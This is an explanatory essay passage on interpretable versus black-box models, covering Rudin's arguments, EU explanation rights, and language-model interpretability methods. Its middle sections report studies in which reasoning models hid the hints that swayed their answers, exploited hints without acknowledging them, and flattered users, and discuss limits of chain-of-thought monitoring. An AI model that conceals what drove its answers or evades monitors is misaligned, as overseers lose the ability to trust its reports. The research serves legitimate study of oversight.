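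The 73% figure overstates the harm, because many mistakes would hardly change the score. A single mistake can matter more in a short model. If a clerk records four prior offences for a 30-year-old man who has three, Rudin's list switches from predicting no arrest to predicting arrest. A fair comparison would count only the mistakes that change a decision, but Rudin doesn't give that number.

Reliabilists could reply that a trial using forms as clerks really fill them in would already include the effect of these mistakes. It would include their average effect, but that doesn't help the man with the wrong record. With the short list, he or his lawyer can see which entry decided his case and check it.

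Reliabilism also depends on somebody testing the model honestly, and Rudin doubts that companies have enough reason to do so. A prisoner may serve extra years because of a mistake in a complicated score, while the company that sold the score loses nothing. In her statement to the US Senate, Rudin describes software that New York City's medical examiner used to analyse mixed DNA samples. A federal judge ordered the office to disclose the code, which let outsiders examine the software and raise concerns about its accuracy, and it eventually went out of use. The judge later cited estimates that, for samples from four or more people, the chance of a wrong conclusion was over 50%.

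### Outputs that people can check

Rudin doesn't insist that people understand a model if it is 100% accurate or if they can easily check its results.

The first exception is hard to apply, because no finite test can establish perfect accuracy. If a model makes no mistakes on 3,000 test cases, its true error rate could still be about 0.1% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 1,000 mistakes in a million cases.

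The second exception covers more cases, including programs that outline organs in scans. But no one can check a prediction that a patient will have a seizure tomorrow until it is too late to act on it. Most of the high-stakes predictions Rudin writes about also can't be checked in time, so her exception concedes little to London.

### Whether a less accurate model can serve patients better

London measures the drawback of a simpler model by its extra mistakes. Hatherley and colleagues reply that the benefit to patients depends on what doctors do with a model, and doctors may ignore one they don't understand. They cite research in which people, especially experts, rejected an algorithm's advice even after seeing the algorithm perform well, and did so more when it seemed opaque.

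Suppose doctors working alone judge 80% of patients correctly. A black box judges 90% correctly, but the doctors follow it for only a random half of their patients, so they judge 85% correctly overall. A readable model judges 87% correctly, and the doctors follow it for a random 90% of their patients. They then judge 86.3% correctly, slightly more than with the black box, even though the black box is more accurate.

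The example works only if readability makes doctors much more willing to follow advice. In the apartment experiments, people followed a two-variable model whose workings they could see no more closely than an eight-variable model whose workings were hidden. The participants were not doctors, but the result is a reason to measure the effect before relying on it. Hatherley and colleagues claim only that a less accurate model *may* do more good, and they accept that black boxes could substantially benefit medicine.

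Their view is also closer to London's than their reply suggests, because he too wants trials that measure patients' health and compare a model with existing care. If doctors ignored a black box, such a trial would show it. A hospital could settle most of this dispute by giving some doctors the black box and others the readable model, then comparing their patients' health.

Grote thinks that simplicity is intuitively appealing but needs a better defence in medicine. He doubts that regressions or decision trees can replace neural networks for reading medical images, and he has more hope for networks with some interpretable parts. His main example is a network from Rudin's group that compares the edges of a breast lesion with stored examples. Its AUC for telling malignant lesions from benign ones was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote notes that nobody knows how the network compares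 with an unconstrained one, or whether it helps doctors make fewer mistakes.

He still prefers models that people understand reasonably well and that work consistently across hospitals to models that do brilliantly in some conditions and "can go horribly wrong" in others. Few people would disagree, but being understandable and working consistently are separate properties, and he offers little evidence that models with one tend to have the other.

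### A person who disputes a decision

Patients may care more about getting the right diagnosis than about the reasons for it. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries whose members were less inclined to favor interpretability over accuracy in health care than in other settings. A patient and a hospital both want the right diagnosis, but an applicant turned down for a loan is in a dispute with the bank. Telling her the model is right 95% of the time doesn't answer her complaint, because her case may be among the 5% it gets wrong.

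To contest a bank's decision, a loan applicant needs the two things Lipton describes: reasons that could turn out to be false, and a way to change the decision if they are. "You missed four payments" is such a reason, but she can hardly disprove "Your profile resembles those of people who defaulted." Even if she shows that a reason is false, the bank must be willing to correct the record and run the model again.

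Some readable models, even long ones, supply such reasons. Rudin describes a model that refuses a loan if any one of a set of conditions holds, such as a recent late payment together with a high share of late payments. The model might contain hundreds of conditions, but the bank needs to show an applicant only one that applies to her, because that one is enough for a refusal. To contest the decision, however, she needs to see all the conditions that apply to her, since she could disprove one and still be refused because of another.

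### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations, such as "with $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified", give one change that would have reversed the decision, though other changes might have reversed it too. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued for such explanations in 2018. Rudin summarises the argument as being that they give people useful information while the model stays secret. A loan applicant learns what she could do next time, and the bank does not have to publish its formula or simplify its model.

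Rudin replies that the most useful explanation is the one that costs the applicant least. Let x be the applicant's present record, x′ a changed record and f the bank's model. The bank should then look for the x′ that minimises

cost(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = approve

How hard it is to make a change depends on the applicant. In Rudin's example, one person could qualify for a loan either by cutting her debt by $5,000 and raising her savings by half, or by finding a job that pays $500 more a week. A parent with young children might find it easier to save, while someone who has just finished a degree might find it easier to change jobs. The bank seldom knows how hard each change would be, and applicants may misjudge it too, for instance if a pay rise proves harder to get than they expected.

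A bank could offer several options and let the applicant choose, or let her try out changes on its website. Either would reduce the problem, though each extra answer would reveal more of the secret model. If the model were public and readable, she could look for the easiest way to get approved herself.

Counterfactuals are also of limited use for contesting a decision. If the bank has overstated an applicant's debt by $1,000, the explanation points her to the mistake. But if the bank has wrongly recorded a bankruptcy, she may hear only about her debt, pay it down and never discover the error.

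### The right to an explanation in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are made entirely by computers and seriously affect someone. When such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. They can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only the preamble mentions an explanation of the decision. In 2019 Rudin complained that it was unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

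The EU Court of Justice settled part of this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her little about its method except that it had given certain personal data equal weight. It also sent her a score indicating very good credit, although the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay.

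The Court held that she had a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. It reasoned that people can't fully use their right to contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. This is also an answer to Krishnan, because the Court treats understanding as necessary for contesting a decision, so human review alone would not be enough.

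The words "actually applied" appear to exclude an explanation that matches the model's outputs but gives the wrong reasons. The Court also held that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't count as an explanation, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. A bank could probably satisfy both requirements by showing an applicant a model with three rules. If it used a large neural network, it would have to find an explanation that was both short and true to the model. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different, which comes close to accepting counterfactual explanations.

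Companies can't refuse to explain a credit score just by claiming a trade secret. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), they must take the claim to an authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The person being scored may therefore have to rely on someone else to check that the explanation is true.

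Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a person has the final say. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk systems, including ones that assess creditworthiness, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. People who believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the system's part in it and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

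The EU amended the Act in 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the main compliance deadline for these systems was postponed by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The duties, such as risk management and human oversight, remain. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so their new deadline does not by itself determine when people can start claiming an explanation. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and argues that the amendments mostly bought time.

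### Rudin's two proposals

European law gives people rights after a decision, whereas Rudin wants to regulate the choice of model beforehand. Her stronger proposal would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box in such a case could count as false advertising. Her weaker proposal would let organisations use black boxes but require them to report how accurate interpretable models are for the same task.

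| Rule | When it takes effect | What it demands | Can an organisation use a black box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | After a fully automated decision | An intelligible account of the procedure actually applied | Yes, if it can give such an account |
| Article 86 | After a decision based on certain high-risk systems | An account of the system's role and the decision's main elements | Yes, if it can give such an account |
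| Rudin's ban | Before use | An interpretable model, if one performs equally well | Only if no such model exists |
| Rudin's reporting rule | Before use | The accuracy of interpretable alternatives | Yes |

The ban would protect people whether or not they ask for an explanation. It would also remove a source of profit, since few customers would pay for each use of a rule that fits on an index card. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing their models to the public. She concedes that an overly broad ban could drive companies away from useful work.

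The ban would be hard to enforce, because no one can prove that an equally accurate interpretable model doesn't exist. A company could search half-heartedly, find nothing and keep its black box. The reporting rule has the same weakness, but Rudin expects companies to search more carefully if outsiders can criticise the figures they publish. This scrutiny would work best if outsiders could try to beat those figures on the same data, which is difficult when the data are medical or criminal records. A public body could hold the records and run the tests. In her Senate statement, Rudin notes that NIST, the US standards agency, already does this for face recognition, and proposes extending its programme to other algorithms.

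## Explaining language models, and building them to be explained

Both of Rudin's proposals assume that someone can build an interpretable model to compare with the black box. But in her August 2026 interview with AIhub, she said "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable", because nobody knows what interpretability means for these neural networks, which power chatbots.

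Most language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the model runs the text so far through a network with billions of weights. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need about 2,500 years to work out a single token from a network with eight billion weights. No one can simulate such a model by hand, and Rudin's usual remedy of using few terms is not available for a network this large.

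Her remark is close to Lipton's thesis about the word "interpretability". Rudin usually chooses a measure of interpretability to suit the task. That is harder for a language model, because the same network may summarise a contract, write code and answer a medical question, and people may need to understand something different each time.

The remark doesn't weaken Rudin's case about loans and bail, where short models remain available. Many uses of language models are also low-stakes or easy to check. But the remark leaves open what to do when someone relies on a language model for important advice that is hard to check.

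### Reasons in the model's own words

The easiest way to get an explanation from a language model is to read the one it writes. Lipton discussed verbal explanations in 2016, using the example of a system in which one network learned which actions to take and a second learned to describe the first's strategy by imitating human players' explanations. He warned that these descriptions might sound plausible without matching how the first network chose its actions.

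Unlike that system, today's reasoning models use the same network to write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, and then to answer. Because that text becomes part of the network's input, it may help produce the answer, like sums worked out on paper. But it may also only justify an answer the network would have given anyway, and people can't tell which by reading it.

Researchers plant hints to test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, then switches to C when researchers add that an expert favours C. Since nothing else has changed, the hint caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention it. Yanda Chen and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2025. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.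 Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they acknowledged it less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, and the hints influenced 10,276 answers. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training method than on its size. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that encouraged them to be consistent (35.5%) or to defer to someone's opinion (53.9%).

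A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young concludes that the models recognise the hint's influence but suppress mention of it when they answer. The gap may instead arise because final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

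These percentages depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. In other work, Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The percentages also depend on the type of hint. When Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles, it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. These rates measure only whether a model acknowledges the planted influence, so a model could mention the expert's opinion every time and still misdescribe everything else that led to its answer.

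### Whether reasoning must be faithful to be useful

Someone who reads a chain of thought to catch misconduct may not need it to be faithful in every respect, since an incomplete account can still reveal it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defended a similar view in its 2025 post *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*, which *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites.

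Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that researchers have to test faithfulness and monitorability separately. In one of their studies, language models analysed computer code for security flaws, and a jury of three other language models graded the analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury was given the code, the full reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. For the main model's analyses, the jury's grades matched those of human experts 42% of the time, while grading every analysis as correct would have matched 53% of the time.

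Even perfectly faithful reasoning helps only readers who can judge it. One analysis claimed that null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text in memory, would make a program reserve too little space. The jury accepted this claim unanimously, but it was wrong because every function involved stops at the same null character.

In their other study, on a small set of cases, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed because of a hint. But a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the result doesn't show that the chain of thought helped. Li and colleagues also searched inside the network for a compact mechanism behind the changed answers. They tried seven kinds of analysis without isolating one, so it remained unknown whether the reasoning was faithful.

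Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve and can work out more without writing it down. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's Astra is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without a chain of thought, and better at controlling what it writes in one. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites a September 2026 *Fortune* report in which safety experts warned that Astra's new design could make future AI agents harder to monitor.

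### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability, in the sense of tracing causes inside a network, doesn't depend on what the model writes. At each layer, the network represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that predicts some property of the text from these numbers. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but the network might not use that information.

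Li and colleagues trained probes to detect whether reasoning about security flaws contained certain steps, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes had AUCs between 0.84 and 0.98, but a classifier given only the words did about as well, so the probes may have only recovered what was already in the text.

The researchers then intervened on the model by holding its activations at their average value along the direction that one probe relied on. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for each of five random directions. That is better evidence that the network uses the information, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

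A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is meant to discover what the activations represent without a list of properties. It rests on the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has numbers to store them in, by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at once. This would explain why a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. If x is the list of activations for one token, the autoencoder approximates it as

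x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, and each z is zero or a positive number that indicates how strongly the feature is present. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

where x̂ is the approximation. The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the activations, and the second keeps most of the z's at zero. Researchers, or another language model, then name each feature by reading the passages that activate it most. They have found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, emotional states and behaviour relevant to safety.

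Rudin's criticism of surrogate models applies less directly to probes and sparse autoencoders than to LIME, because they use the network's own activations, and researchers can change those activations to see whether the output changes as they expect. But a sparse autoencoder is still a second model that approximates part of the network. It can reconstruct the activations well using directions that the network doesn't use, just as a surrogate can match a black box's predictions using the wrong variables.

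### Random features and rival circuits

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem with artificial activations whose true features they knew. They built each activation, a list of 100 numbers, by combining about 20 of 3,200 features. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

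No one knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with three deliberately limited versions. In the first, the directions stayed fixed at random values. In the second, what activated each feature was random, apart from its threshold. In the third, the directions could move during training but had to stay close to their random starting points. If the standard scores measured whether an autoencoder had discovered real features, the fully trained ones should have scored much higher.

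| Measure | Fully trained | Limited |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Another model can predict from a feature's description which texts activate it | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| A single feature identifies a concept, such as a text's topic | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing features edits one fact and leaves others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last measure tests whether researchers can, for example, make a model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak.

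The comparison is weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than it appears in the table. The limited autoencoder that reconstructed 79% of the variation was the third kind, whose directions could turn by up to 37 degrees. In lists of 2,304 numbers, as in the main model studied, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a turn of 37 degrees leaves a lot of room to learn. Autoencoders with completely random directions reconstructed only 58% of the variation and scored about 0.6 on editing facts. They did match fully trained autoencoders at identifying concepts in one comparison, probably because some of the tens of thousands of random features will fit any given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

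Even when an explanation passes strict causal tests, a different explanation may pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program can compute this with different algorithms, such as "at least one is true, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

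The researchers looked for parts of the network that could do the task alone, and for ways to match their internal values to the steps of an algorithm. They also copied internal values from one run into another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Many parts did the task perfectly, and each had several possible interpretations. More than one algorithm passed the copying test, and the same algorithm could fit several places in the network.

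Here, several incompatible accounts of how a single model works pass the same tests, whereas in the Rashomon effect many models fit the same data. The networks were tiny, and nobody can check every candidate explanation in a large one, so the finding doesn't show how common the problem is in language models. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it only has to predict or control what the network does. But the tests are not enough for a user who wants to know which algorithm the network actually follows.

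### The dispute over studying internals

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), describe the field's explanations as causal accounts of a model's internals that evidence can refute. They add that the best explanation depends on the concepts a person already has and what they want to use it for. An engineer who wants to make a crude change needs less detail than one who wants to guarantee performance. This applies Lipton's demand for a stated purpose to a method that looks more objective than most.

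In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) argues against the view that such research is hopeless. People built neural networks and can inspect every part of them, so he thinks networks should be easier to study than living things, which biologists continue to study. He also lists practical gains, such as Zeiler and Fergus's use of a new attribution method in 2013 to find a better image classifier. More recently, the discovery of "induction heads", components that continue patterns seen earlier in a text, helped researchers design other kinds of language model.

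Potts also counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability, which makes it easier to credit the field with progress. He is more guarded about safety, where he says he still has no success story. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the training and instructions. As far as the public knows, analysis of the network's internals played no part. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

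Hendrycks and Hiscott are more pessimistic. Their AI Frontiers commentary, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), responds partly to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had written that an "MRI for AI" might be possible within five to ten years. They compare language models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following each molecule. They also doubt that anyone could compress terabytes of weights into a paragraph without losing the unusual cases, where many of the dangers lie. They add that if a model could be compressed that far, it probably didn't need to be so large.

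That last step resembles Rudin's argument that a perfect explanation would make the black box unnecessary. Neither argument rules out a short, correct explanation of one behaviour.

Their evidence from the field's record is harder to answer. Researchers at DeepMind spent months studying a group of units that helped the Chinchilla model with one task, and the units did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025 DeepMind announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The AI Frontiers article recommends studying patterns across many units instead, and changing those patterns to make models more honest or to remove dangerous knowledge. Success would show that researchers can control the model, which doesn't require knowing how it works step by step.

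### Steerling-8B and its concept layer

Rudin's general advice is to build understanding into a model when designing it. Guide Labs, a company that makes interpretable models, has tried this with language models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe the company's Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion weights. They argue that post-hoc methods search for a structure that nothing in ordinary training pushes a network to develop. Julius Adebayo, who led the randomisation tests of saliency maps, supervised the project.

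To make a list of concepts, the company first had a language model write about 500 million descriptive tags for 44 million short passages. Software grouped these tags into more than 33,000 concepts, from broad subjects to fine technical points. A smaller model then labeled the training text with the concepts.

Steerling passes its activations through a concept layer just before it chooses a token. The layer splits the activations h into three parts:

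h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, u is a similar sum for about 100,000 concepts that the model learned without labels, and the residual ε is what remains. The final step of the network is linear, so the score for each possible token is the sum of the scores from k, u and ε. Suppose the word "goal" scores 9, with 5 from the concept "football", 1 from other named concepts, 2 from unnamed ones and 1 from the residual. Removing "football" at this layer would lower the score to exactly 4.

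Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable, for a given kind of question, if its training meets five conditions:

- Nativeness: the concepts or other variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
- Agreement: the explanation correctly predicts how the output will change when someone alters those variables.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for such alterations.
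- Interpretation: each concept's description correctly tells people what it encodes.
- Coverage: the explanation accounts for at least a stated share of the prediction, and reports what is left over.

The definition is narrower than its name suggests. "We do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable," they write. The concept layer shows how concepts contribute to a token, but the billions of weights that determine which concepts are active are as opaque as in any other network. ProtoPNet is limited in the same way, since people can read its last steps but not its first.

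### What the concept scores establish

The three parts would add up exactly even if the concepts were meaningless, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. The important questions are therefore how much the concepts contribute and whether their names fit.

By the company's measure, concepts account for 87.6% of the scores in the base model and 89.3% in the version trained to follow instructions. Those figures include unnamed concepts. If named concepts contributed 1 to a score, unnamed ones 8 and the residual 1, concepts would account for 90% of the score, but named concepts for only 10%.

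To check the names, the company showed people lists of words typical of 100 concepts. The participants judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and found them incoherent in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, people then rated how well different names fitted the words. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people 3.50, and names taken from similar but wrong concepts less than 3. This is good evidence that the automatic names suit the labelled text. The company separately used a language model to judge whether they also describe what the trained network encodes, and the average rating was about 3.8 out of 5.

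Concept leakage also remains possible. To guard against it, Madsen and colleagues often replaced the model's concept scores with the true labels early in training, but they phased this out so the model would learn to work without the labels. After instruction training, their measure of overlap between named and unnamed concepts rose from 1.5 to 2.9 (lower is better).

Steerling can also estimate which words of a prompt mattered. It is trained to fill in masked words, so inputs with missing words resemble its training data, which removes one common objection to methods that delete parts of the input. But the estimates come from Integrated Gradients, one of the methods for which Bilodeau and colleagues proved that attributions can be no better than random guessing at showing how a complex model responds to changes in its input.

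### The cost in capability

The table compares Steerling's average benchmark scores with those of other open models of similar size, using the results that Madsen and colleagues report.

| Version | Steerling-8B | Average of the other models | Best of the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 51.6 | 57.8 | 67.3 |
| Trained to follow instructions | 33.6 | 45.4 | 55.4 |

Steerling's base model performs about 11% below the average of its peers, which had 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training. The instruction-following version, which is closer to what people use, performs about 26% below. Neither gap measures the effect of interpretability alone, because Steerling also had less training and different data.

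A separate experiment measures that overhead more directly. The company trained small language models with and without the concept layer, over a roughly thousandfold range of computing power. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the layer adds a small overhead that doesn't grow with scale. Part of the reason is that the list of concepts is fixed, so the layer's share of the weights shrinks as models grow, from about 89% in a model with 10 million weights to 4% in Steerling.

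The experiment supports their conclusion over the range they tested, but is weaker evidence about much larger models. Taken literally, their fitted curves imply that models with the concept layer would eventually predict text better than those without it. That is probably an artefact because, as they acknowledge, the oversized layer holds back the smallest models and makes later progress look faster. The curves predicted Steerling's error fairly well (2.61 against an actual 2.72), but this doesn't show how well the same model would have done without the layer. Guide Labs also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it offers Steerling through its own product.

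### Networks with few connections

OpenAI tried to simplify the network itself in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). Most language models are transformers, a type of network whose units are normally densely connected. The researchers trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights had to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed every part of the network that the task didn't need.

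One task was to close quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit that remained, one unit detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. A later step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching mark. A person can follow this whole process, but cannot follow any of Steerling's computation before its concept layer.

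Making the weights sparser reduced the models' capability by more than Guide Labs reports for its concept layer, though larger models offered a better balance between capability and readability. The researchers had difficulty keeping circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than a modern chatbot has. The work of Méloux and colleagues is another reason for caution, since they found several perfect explanations even for a network with six hidden units.

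### Which of Lipton's senses each approach satisfies

None of these approaches makes a whole language model simulatable, and none provides algorithmic transparency, because nobody can prove much about what training such a network will produce. They differ mainly in how decomposable they make the model.

| Approach | Kind of understanding, in Lipton's terms |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning | A verbal explanation. It may also be part of the computation, but reading it doesn't establish that |
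| Probes | Post-hoc evidence that information is present, which becomes evidence of use only if an intervention confirms it |
| Sparse autoencoders | A post-hoc attempt at decomposability, with no guarantee that the parts are the network's own |
| Steerling-8B | Decomposability of the last step, as far as the concepts have accurate names |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Decomposability of circuits for simple tasks, some of them small enough to simulate |

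The last two rows suggest an answer to Rudin's question about what interpretability could mean for a language model. People might ask for transparency about one specified step or behaviour at a time. A hospital that uses a language model to summarise records could then ask whether anyone can follow how the model handles a patient's allergies, even if no one yet understands the rest of what it does.
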